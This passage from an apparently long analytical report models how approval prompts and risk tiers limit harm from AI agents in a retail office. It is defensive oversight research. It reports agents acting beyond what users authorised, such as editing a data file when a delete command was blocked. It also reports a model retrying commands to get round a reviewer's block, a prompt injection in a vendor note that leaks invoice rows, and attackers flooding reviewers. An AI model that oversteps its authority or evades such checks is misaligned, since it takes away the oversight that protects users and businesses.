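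GitLab and AWS differ most on medium-risk actions. On GitLab, an agent waits for approval by default before changing a record. Under the AWS scheme, the same change could go ahead with a notice if somebody rated it medium. The rating doesn't determine which default is better, because it describes how much harm a call could do, not how much interruption is justified to prevent it. A notice is enough when the operator can reverse the change before it does harm. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals.

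Read literally, the "or" in the approve tier means that an irreversible action needs approval however small the stakes, so even a thank-you email to a customer would have to wait. A shop that sends 200 of these a day would soon have a queue. AWS suggests monitoring queue length, which would reveal the problem, but the shop would still have to decide how much potential harm justifies requiring approval for an irreversible action.

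In AWS's guidance, the gateway is responsible for denying calls, and at the higher levels of maturity it refuses any call that no policy permits. The three tiers sort the remaining calls, so none of them means "deny".

### Operator's policy and what followed it

OpenAI's January 2025 policy for Operator used confirmation, supervision or refusal to manage risk. OpenAI rated tasks and actions by the harm they could do and how easily the user could reverse it. Operator was supposed to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. Watch mode added supervision on sensitive websites. OpenAI wanted Operator to refuse tasks involving banking transactions, stock trading or other high-stakes decisions. But refusal depended on the model too, whereas a deny rule in software would have blocked every call it matched. In OpenAI's test on artificial examples, Operator refused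 94% of the tasks it should have refused.

OpenAI later merged Operator into ChatGPT agent. That product is no longer available either, and OpenAI's page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which can run a browser on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the user must by default approve each new website before ChatGPT opens it. The user can instead let ChatGPT check the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow every website, which OpenAI advises against. Even on an allowed site, ChatGPT still asks before consequential actions such as making a payment or confirming a booking, and the task pauses until the user answers.

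OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes how users choose when ChatGPT must ask for approval in connected apps, such as a mailbox. They can have it ask about everything, or let it proceed without asking for reads, for low-risk actions or, in some apps, for everything. The user picks the tier at which prompts begin, but OpenAI's system judges which actions count as low-risk. ChatGPT may also deny a sensitive request without asking the user.

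OpenAI's *Computer use* guide gives developers a more detailed mapping:

- The user must take over for the last step of a password change, or to get past a browser's safety warning.
- The agent must always ask immediately before it deletes data, sends a message, confirms a financial transaction or installs newly downloaded software.
- The agent can log in to a site, upload files or rename them without asking again if the user's original request explicitly allowed it.

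Taking over is not quite allow, ask or deny, because the software denies the step to the agent but the task continues when a person performs it. The guide has no separate level for refusal, and it places financial transactions, some of which Operator refused, under confirmation. The guide is advice to developers, so this does not show that ChatGPT itself has become more permissive.

### A decision table for the office agent

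The retailer can now turn its tiers into rules. The agent may use low-risk tools without asking for approval. It must ask before using a medium-risk tool, though an employee may loosen this rule for one task. For high-risk tools, it must ask every time.

| Call | Tier | Default rule | Who may loosen it | When a permission expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail, read files or draft email | Low | Allow | No need | At the administrator's review every six months |
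| Send email to the address on the customer's order | Medium | Ask | The employee, for that address | At the end of the task |
| Send email to another address, or with text from an unrelated file | High | Ask | Nobody | After one email |
| Issue a refund | High | Ask | Nobody | After one refund |
| Run a shell command | High | Deny | The administrator, who may change it to ask | At the end of the day |
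| Use a new or altered tool | Not rated | Deny | The administrator, after rating the tool | When the tool changes, or after six months |

The row for other addresses adds the rule for sequences that Rater A's tiers lacked. If a stranger's message tells the agent to forward invoices, the stranger's address will normally not match the order, and the call moves up a tier. An attacker who has placed an order could get past the address check, so the row also covers text from unrelated files. The shell has a stricter rule than its tier requires because none of the office's tasks need a shell. A clerk with authority over payments answers the refund prompts, and the employee who set the task answers the others.

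Existing products differ widely in how they treat unknown tools and destinations. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's own engineers let Codex reach expected internet addresses, but they block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones. In ChatGPT workspaces for large organisations and universities, however, OpenAI generally leaves new apps and plugins off until an administrator has reviewed them. The difference makes sense because an engineer who has just asked for documentation can often tell whether an unfamiliar website belongs to the task, while an office employee who sees the name of an unfamiliar tool does not have enough information to answer an approval prompt. For the retailer, "deny until rated" is the better default, although it delays anyone who wants a new tool.

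Annotations from a tool's author can reduce that delay. OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that they can determine whether Codex needs approval to call the tool. Since annotations can be false, the administrator should set the approval rule for any server that the retailer does not control.

Only someone accountable for the harm should be able to loosen a rule. ChatGPT does not offer members of a managed workspace the option to always allow an app's actions. Claude Code ignores a project's own settings file if the file would start a session with prompts turned off, so opening a stranger's downloaded project does not turn them off. The agent should not be able to loosen the rules either. Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own interface, which it treats as an attempt to change the agent's permissions.

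How long an approval lasts gets less attention than the approval prompt, though a permission may outlast the reason for it. When a user of Anthropic's Claude Code approves a shell command and chooses "don't ask again", the program normally saves a rule that applies to every future session in that code repository. The corresponding permission to edit files ends with the session. The shell gets the longer permission even though it is the more powerful tool, but its rule covers only matching commands.

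GitLab's approvals currently end with the session. *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, a GitLab proposal now on hold, would let users save them in a file. It argues that once a user has deliberately decided to trust a tool, asking again adds friction but no security. That holds for a harmless read, but it is weaker for an email permission that an employee granted in March for one order and has forgotten by September. The proposal includes a useful way to narrow a broad permission. When several rules match, the strictest one applies, so a user can allow a program's commands in general and still require a prompt for the command that publishes code.

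For whole tools, AWS recommends a register that records the reviewed version, the sensitivity of the data and the review's expiry date. If a server changes a tool after the administrator has rated it, pinning the version keeps the agent on the old one until somebody has reviewed the new one.

### How defaults erode

Users can override a careful default. In June 2026, most Claude Code users still got prompts by default, but 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for Bash, the program that runs shell commands, according to Anthropic. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

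Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as broad. A user who allows every command beginning with "python" may be thinking of a test script, but the rule also matches a Python program that deletes a folder or uploads a customer list. Anthropic doesn't make clear which group the percentages refer to. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone with a rule had allowed nearly any command. If they are shares of only the users who had made a rule, about half of those users had done so, or roughly 24% of active users.

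Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash. That click may have covered only one harmless command, so the figure is best read as the share of users who had loosened the default at least once. Permission prompts were off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions.

Some of those users may have had good reasons to turn prompts off. A programmer who runs the agent on a disposable machine with no valuable data risks little by doing so, and Anthropic's figures do not separate such cases from work on a company's live systems. The figures also cover programmers, who can edit a settings file more easily than most office workers, and Anthropic published them in an announcement in which it argued for replacing routine prompts. Still, a quarter of sessions is too many to attribute to a few reckless users.

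The available settings probably contribute. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that until April 2026, Codex users could choose only between a default mode that frequently asked for approval and a Full Access mode that removed both the interruptions and the oversight. Someone who wanted fewer prompts for routine work had to give up the prompts for dangerous work too. OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer an automated reviewer as a middle option, and Anthropic has made its version the default for most new Claude Code sessions.

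The same thing could happen at the retailer without anyone changing the tiers. An employee tired of approving order confirmations might create an allow rule for the email tool that is meant for known customers but matches every recipient. The agent could then send invoices to a stranger without asking for approval, even though the decision table would still show "ask" for email to a new address. To find out which gates still work, the administrator has to check the allow rules and permission modes on each employee's computer as well as the table.

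## Does approving every call reduce exposure?

The retailer's decision table lets some calls run without a person's approval. Requiring approval for every call would ensure that a person sees each harmful one, but this prevents harm only if the person refuses it, and the evidence on how often people do so is discouraging.

### Coverage times catch rate

Suppose the office agent would make *N* harmful calls in a month, each doing *s* dollars of damage, so that the exposure is *N* × *s*. The gate fires on a share *c* of those calls, which is its coverage. The approver refuses a share *r* of the harmful calls that the gate presents, which is the catch rate. The approver therefore stops *N* × *c* × *r* calls and prevents *N* × *c* × *r* × *s* dollars of damage. Dividing by the original exposure gives

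share of exposure removed = *c* × *r*

If an approval gate sends 40 of 50 harmful calls to a reviewer, its coverage is 0.8. If the reviewer refuses ten of those 40, the catch rate is 0.25. The gate then blocks ten of the 50 harmful calls, which removes 20% of the exposure.

Requiring approval for every call raises coverage to 1, so the share of exposure removed equals the catch rate. A clerk who refuses one harmful call in seven still leaves six-sevenths of the exposure in place. At that catch rate, raising coverage from 0.9 to 1 removes only a further 1.4% of the original exposure, while doubling the catch rate at 0.9 coverage removes a further 13%.

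The formula assumes that all harmful calls are equally severe. In the earlier refund example, the first clerk had a catch rate of 73% but removed 32% of the exposure, while the second had a catch rate of 9% and removed 60%. When severities differ, each refusal has to be weighted by the damage it prevents.

The formula also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several requests, saw the agent carry on by another route, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Newer models seem less likely to work around a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that after an automated reviewer blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship in July 2026, tried to get round the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command.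 GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never tried. Even if all of Sol's attempts had succeeded, they would have cancelled only a twentieth of the benefit of refusing.

### How often the agent asks

Software can guarantee that every call to a named tool, such as the refund function, requires approval. When the model decides whether to ask, coverage depends on how reliably it asks. OpenAI's January 2025 figures for Operator are an early measure of this second kind of gate.

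Without safeguards, Operator's model made 13 errors on 100 everyday prompts. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including two bulk removals of email labels and a wrong item in a food order. With so few prompts, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

OpenAI relied mainly on confirmations to reduce the harm from mistakes. The 92% confirmation rate mentioned earlier is an average over 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk by about 90%, but it does not explain how it got that figure.

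The 92% measures how often the model asks for confirmation. OpenAI reports no test of whether a user who reads "Would you like me to send it?" notices that the recipient is wrong. According to the formula, 92% coverage produces a 90% reduction only if users refuse 98% of the wrong actions they see (0.90 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.98). OpenAI may have treated a mistake as harmless once the model had asked about it. If so, the 90% is close to the largest reduction confirmations could achieve, even with perfectly attentive users.

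The 92% may be too high even as a measure of coverage. Coverage is the share of harmful calls on which the gate fires, but the 607 tasks included actions that required the model to ask for approval whether or not it had made a mistake. A model that misreads a "Send" button as "Save draft" will click it without asking, because it has not identified the action as sending. Such mistakes would lower coverage of harmful calls.

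Newer models ask for confirmation about as often. When OpenAI replaced Operator's model in May 2025, the rate on the same test rose to 94%, and to 100% for financial transactions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives Sol scores of 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for general confirmations. The general score stayed between 0.91 and 0.94 across all seven models in OpenAI's comparison, starting with GPT-5.2. If these scores measure the same thing as Operator's, OpenAI's models now ask before nearly every payment but take about one in fourteen actions in the general category without asking.

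In September 2026, OpenAI also published results that come closer to measuring exposure. It gave models deliberately difficult office tasks, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, written instructions on when the model must stop and ask. The policy cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate of unintended outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

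These results measure the models' behavior but not how well a person judged their questions, so they don't establish the catch rate. They also show that asking prevents less harm as the agent improves. The policy prevented about 11 unintended outcomes per 100 with Sol and fewer than one with Astra.

### How often people refuse

Anthropic measured the catch rate directly in an experiment published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no damage.

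Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

With this many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points. The decline over a session is harder to interpret because each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not report how it chose when each tester would see the command. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, part of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

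Other features of the experiment probably made the catch rate lower than it would be at work. The testers did not know the code and had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer who guards a company's customer database has more reason to read a prompt and a better chance of understanding it. On the other hand, the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager agent's mistake often looks like progress on the task. People who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual.

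Anthropic had a commercial interest in a low figure. It published the result in the announcement that made its automated reviewer the default for most new sessions, where it also reported that the reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Simon Willison accepted that confirmation fatigue is real, but he wanted more independent verification of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting prompt injection.

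Despite its experiment's result, Anthropic recommends in the same announcement that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier article, it conceded that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The 13.6% figure is therefore better read as a measure of routine clicking than as a limit on what an attentive expert can catch.

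Two smaller studies found much higher catch rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 66 of their 120 malicious requests, so they caught 45%. Volunteers who saw more informative screens did better.

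In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 35 people who had set standing rules in advance let through 148 of 245 such actions, so they blocked about 40%. People who approved each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more, or about 60%.

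| Study | Approvers | Harmful requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One planted in each session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of each action | One of three groups of lay users | 7 of 18 | About 60% |

The tasks and the people differed, so no single factor explains the spread in results, but the frequency of dangerous requests probably contributed. Someone who sees a malicious request every other time soon learns to look for them. Experiments on visual search, including simulated baggage screening, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Most prompts in ordinary work are harmless, and Anthropic's experiment comes closest of the three to that condition.

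Hossain and colleagues cite three earlier studies of security warnings that found related problems. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few users read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept a consent dialog out of habit when it resembles familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design. A prompt's design therefore partly explains a low catch rate, and the prompts in most agents are poor. Wang and colleagues found that most production prompts show a raw command on a single line, which a programmer may be able to judge but other users typically cannot.

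Multiplying Operator's coverage (0.92) by Anthropic's catch rate (0.136) gives about 0.125, so on those figures approval would remove about 12.5% of exposure, compared with the 90% that OpenAI stated. The calculation shows how much OpenAI's figure depends on attentive users, but it is not an estimate for any real product. The coverage comes from a browsing agent that asked questions in plain English, and the catch rate comes from programmers reading commands. Nobody measured both on the same calls, and the harms were not equally severe. With Yan's catch rate instead, the reduction would be about 55%.

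### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. That may well be true, but users who review each prompt carefully could also approve 97% of them.

Let *d* be the share of prompts that are harmful, *r* the catch rate, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses anyway, perhaps because another command would be quicker. Then

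refusal rate = *d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 prompts are harmful. A careful user refuses all 10, along with 290 harmless ones, while a careless user refuses 300 harmless prompts and approves all 10 harmful ones. Both approve 97% of prompts, although their catch rates (the share of harmful prompts refused) are 100% and zero. When harmful prompts are this rare, the catch rate can change the refusal rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

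A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a reviewer is careless. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox, but denied 90.3% of the synthetic overeager actions in a separate test.

Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. An earlier Anthropic article put the rate at 93%. The rise to 97% might mean that users had become less attentive, that the agent had become more reliable, or that Anthropic had counted different sessions. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a person's repeated approvals may likewise reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

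Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, which shows that they are willing to refuse when they disagree. But the comparison with plans doesn't settle the question either. Users may have asked for a plan because the task was unclear or important, and nobody can calculate the share of harmful plans they caught without knowing how many plans were harmful.

A planted test avoids this difficulty because the tester knows which requests are harmful. The retailer could add a few fake refund requests to the clerk's queue, each with a mismatched customer or a suspicious amount, and set up so that approving one moves no money. The catch rate would be the share of these requests that the clerk refuses.

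A small test gives only a rough estimate of the clerk's catch rate. If the clerk refuses three of 20 planted refunds, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 36%. Planting more would narrow the range, but it would also make suspicious refunds more common, and the clerk might start to look for them. A clerk who learns to recognise the fakes would score well without catching more real errors. The planted refunds therefore have to be rare and varied, so the retailer may need several months to collect enough results.

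### Harm that got past approval

Data from real use is less artificial than data from an experiment, but the way sessions are selected can bias the results. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. On the ten-point severity scale, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. Unrequested harm rated 7 or higher occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer on.

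The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, of which 20 contain serious harm. If the systems flag about 320 manual sessions and 830 automated ones, including all 20 harmful ones in each mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Users also chose their own mode. Someone who works on a live database may keep manual approval on because mistakes there can do serious damage, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

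Anthropic found the same gap at every severity level, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't remove either problem. The comparison also can't show how much harm manual approval prevented, because it had no group without a reviewer. It does show that serious harm sometimes gets past manual approval.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them (36%).

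In 80 of the 105 reports, the action was approved automatically, often because the user had turned on a mode that skips prompts. These are failures of coverage, since nobody saw the call. In 31 reports, a prompt appeared but did not show what the command would do to the user's files. These are failures to catch. Some reports fall into both groups. One prompt for a command that runs a Python setup file looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the file contained, and the user could not have spotted the danger by reading the prompt.

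Coverage also failed in ways users had not chosen. In 77 reports, the product had a rule for its built-in file tools, but the agent could perform the same operations through the shell. For example, an agent that could not open a file with the file tool printed the file's contents with a shell command. A retailer that believes it has put every call behind a gate may have missed some of these routes.

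The 290 reports can't be used to calculate a catch rate, because a user who refuses a harmful command has no damage to report. The reports, 205 of which are GitHub issues, also overrepresent people who post on programming sites. But the 80 cases of automatic approval show a weakness in asking about every call. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything, so a policy that starts with 100% coverage may not keep it. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with prompts turned off. If harmful calls were spread evenly across sessions, coverage could be no higher than 75%, and with Anthropic's catch rate the gate would remove about 10% of exposure.

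### How approving wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight requires. It draws on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about what she called the ironies of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, and so is least prepared at the rare moments when the machine needs help.

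Approval fatigue sets in over a session, and a break may relieve it, but a break won't restore the skill an approver loses over a longer period. A clerk who used to look up each order and decide on the refund knows what an odd request looks like. After a year of pressing "approve", the same clerk may have forgotten, and a clerk hired during that year may never have learned.

People also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts save time and usually work, so people keep using them until an agent departs from its plan.

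Mitchell and colleagues add a more speculative worry about training. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work, training may reward an agent for whatever tired people approve, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim. This would make later approvers' jobs even harder.

The evidence is stronger for fatigue than for the rest. Anthropic found a lower catch rate late in sessions, which is consistent with fatigue, although people who reached the fiftieth prompt may differ from those who didn't. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on evidence from other kinds of automation and from people who use chatbots to write or reason. They cite no study that tracked the catch rate of people approving agent calls over months, which would be the best test of their argument.

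They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a person judges a search result before acting on it, whereas an agent acts by itself and its user has to follow a plan of many steps as it unfolds. That is a fair description of a long coding session, but it fits the refund clerk less well, since the clerk judges one payment at a time and can look up the order. Fatigue is a risk in both jobs, but the programmer should find it harder to keep track of the agent.

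Some of the remedies they propose do not depend on the approver noticing the problem. An employer can enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without the agent. At the retailer, the clerk could use the original emails to decide one day's refunds each month. That would take a few hours and preserve the knowledge the clerk needs to refuse a refund.

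### What a weak gate can still do

The formula counts only the harmful calls that an approver refuses, but a gate can reduce harm in other ways, such as deterrence. An employee who might have asked the agent to refund a friend may not try it if a clerk in another department has to approve the payment. Deterrence works only if the approver is someone other than the person who wants the refund, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has measured the effect.

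A gate also slows the agent down. Volunteers who saw the conventional prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16 seconds per decision. At that pace, approving 500 wrong emails one by one would take more than two hours, whereas an agent without a gate could send them in a minute or two. In that time, a customer may reply or a colleague may notice the mistake.

Repetition makes a low catch rate more useful. If an approver has a 13.6% chance of refusing each wrong email, and the first refusal stops the run, the chance of stopping it within ten emails is 1 − 0.864¹⁰, or about 77%. On average, about six of the 500 would go out. This assumes the decisions are independent, which is optimistic because someone who misjudges the first email will probably misjudge the next one for the same reason. Repetition also doesn't help when a single email discloses a medical letter.

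Approval also keeps a person informed. A clerk who sees every refund may notice that the agent has begun to confuse two customers with the same surname, even if the first few mistakes go through. But a notification provides the same information without making anyone wait, so keeping people informed is not a reason to require approval.

Finally, even a low catch rate reduces exposure. The retailer's refunds carried an inherent exposure of 5,000 dollars a month. If the clerk catches 13.6% of it, the gate saves 680 dollars. Approving 1,000 refunds at 16 seconds each takes about four and a half hours, or roughly 110 dollars at 25 dollars an hour. The clerk will also refuse some legitimate refunds, and those customers will complain. The gate probably still pays for itself, and a catch rate of 3% would be enough to cover the clerk's time.

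By the same arithmetic, asking about every call can reduce exposure less than asking only about refunds. Suppose the agent also makes 20,000 mail searches and file reads a month, with a combined exposure of 1,000 dollars. Approving them all would take about 89 hours. If the extra prompts lowered the clerk's catch rate to the 5% that Anthropic found late in sessions, the gate would remove 5% of the total exposure of 6,000 dollars, or 300 dollars a month. That is less than half of what the clerk saved by reviewing only the refunds.

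## How tiers and approval gates strengthen each other

Tiers make an approval gate more effective by sparing the clerk routine prompts, such as those for mail searches and file reads. The gate can also improve the tiers, since refusals and incidents show where a rating is wrong. How well the combination works depends on how much of the harm comes from the tier that the gate covers.

### From fewer prompts to more refusals

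Suppose the office agent makes 300 calls on a busy day and the retailer rates 30 of them high-risk. Requiring approval for only those 30 cuts the clerk's prompts from 300 to 30. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a count the clerk would not reach in a day with 30 prompts.

The remaining prompts are also more likely to involve harmful calls. If three of the 300 calls are harmful and two of those three are in the high tier, harmful calls rise from 1% of the clerk's prompts to almost 7%. People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common, so even a clerk who isn't tired should catch a larger share of the harmful calls they see.

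*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When that number was set to 25, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

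Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption about fatigue, so it is not evidence about real people. The retailer shouldn't copy the 64% either, because Turan labelled two-thirds of the test actions as needing approval or blocking, and the reviewer had to look at most actions to catch many of those. In an office where one call in a hundred is harmful, the best share to review would probably be far smaller.

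An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by burying one malicious request among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a policy sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, such an attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless requests. When a policy sent 26%, the attack failed every time until the attacker had added about 100 harmless requests. Tiers therefore give the reviewer some protection against flooding, though an attacker can still wear the reviewer down with enough requests.

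### How much harm the top tier must contain

A gate on only the top tier misses every harmful call in the lower tiers, so the clerk's higher catch rate has to make up for those misses. Let *h* be the share of harmful calls that the retailer placed in the top tier. Let *r*ₐ be the clerk's catch rate when every call needs approval, and *r*ₜ the catch rate when only top-tier calls do.

Gating everything removes *r*ₐ of the exposure, and gating only the top tier removes *h* × *r*ₜ. The selective gate is better when

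*h* > *r*ₐ ÷ *r*ₜ

With 5% and 17% as stand-ins for the two catch rates, the break-even share is 0.05 ÷ 0.17, or about 29%. The retailer does better with the selective gate if more than about 29% of the harmful calls are in the top tier.

The 5% catch rate is a pessimistic estimate for the whole day, because it applies only to prompts late in a session. If the clerk catches 17% of harmful calls during the first 50 prompts of a 300-prompt day and 5% during the other 250, the average is 7%. The break-even share then rises to 41%, and it rises much further if fatigue matters less.

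| Assumption about gating everything | Catch rate, all calls | Catch rate, top tier only | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk is tired throughout | 5% | 17% | 29% |
| The clerk tires after 50 of 300 prompts | 7% | 17% | 41% |
| The clerk matches the average tester | 13.6% | 17% | 80% |
| The reviewer never tires | 17% | 17% | 100% |

On the busy day described above, two of the three harmful calls were in the top tier, so *h* was 67%. The selective gate would stop an average of 2 × 0.17 = 0.34 harmful calls a day, and the full gate would stop 3 × 0.07 = 0.21. The selective gate would therefore stop more, but it would still let almost nine in ten harmful calls through.

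When harms differ in size, *h* should be the share of expected damage in the top tier. In the retailer's earlier example, refunds accounted for 5,000 of the combined 6,000 dollars, or 83%, which is above every threshold in the table except the last. A tier based on severity helps because it can contain most of the damage even when it contains few of the mistakes.

The 17% figure is the weakest because the experiment compared different people, so it can't show whether the same person would catch more after switching to selective approval. If the clerk clicks through 30 prompts as carelessly as 300, the selective gate reduces coverage without making the reviews more careful.

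### Harmful calls in the wrong tier

Under selective approval, a harmful call with a low rating runs before anyone sees it, however attentive the clerk is. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happened in Claude Code's auto mode. The software lets the agent read files freely and edit files inside the project without review, the latter because programmers can usually restore an earlier version. The classifier reviews most other calls, including shell commands.

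Ji and colleagues gave the agent 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "my stale job" on a cluster where similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were file edits. Fifty-one of these edits were unauthorised, and all of them went through. For example, when the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored data, it edited the file that listed the data instead.

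The reviewed tier therefore contained 91 of the 142 unauthorised actions, so *h* was 64%. The classifier blocked 27 of those 91, a catch rate of 30%. Multiplying *h* by the catch rate gives 19%, the share of all unauthorised actions that auto mode stopped.

If the reviewer were a tired person, 64% would be enough to justify exempting file edits from review. A classifier doesn't tire, so the last row of the table applies, and leaving any tier unreviewed only reduces the number of catches. At the same 30% catch rate, reviewing the edits would have stopped about 15 more. According to Anthropic, the exemption spares routine coding the delay of a classifier call. That trade is sensible for source code, but worse when a project folder contains the live list of a company's jobs or customers. These results come from stress tests on an April 2026 version and don't give the error rate for ordinary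 work.

A rating based on a call's text can also be wrong, as with git push. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard build command that removes only replaceable files in one project folder but deletes the source code and its history in another.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each shell command in a sandbox first, gives a separate model a short report of what changed, and restores the earlier state if that model blocks the command. They tested it on tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroyed a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Caper works because the sandbox can undo local changes, so the retailer couldn't use it to test an email or a refund. Restoring the sandbox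 would not bring back the message or the money.

### Spending more time on fewer prompts

A shorter queue also leaves time for better prompts. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers took a median of 16.3 seconds to answer a conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds to answer a fuller one. At those speeds, 300 conventional prompts take about 82 minutes a day, while 30 fuller prompts take about 17. The clerk can take twice as long over each decision and still save more than an hour a day. Using the fuller prompt for all 300 calls would take 166 minutes.

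The fuller screen was meant for requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks for permission to send it. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so an approver who sees only a short prompt has no reason to refuse.

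The 80 volunteers, with 20 using each of four screens, made 960 decisions about email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. The first screen showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact arguments. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined the relevant ones into a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

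| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The catch rate rose from 45% on the first screen to about 76% on the fourth, and most of the gain came from adding information. It is uncertain whether organising that information helped further. After adjustment, the consequence statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

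All four catch rates would probably be lower at work, where far fewer than half the requests are malicious. The fuller screen also led people to refuse 14.2% of legitimate requests instead of 8.3%. At 30 legitimate prompts a day, that means about four wrong refusals instead of two or three. At 300, it would mean about 43, which is another reason to reserve the fuller screen for the top tier.

These figures also fit the break-even condition. For a choice between short prompts for everything and consequence statements for the top tier, the break-even share is 45 ÷ 76, or about 59%, even if nobody gets tired. The retailer's refunds would also meet that condition.

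### Supervising calls that do not wait

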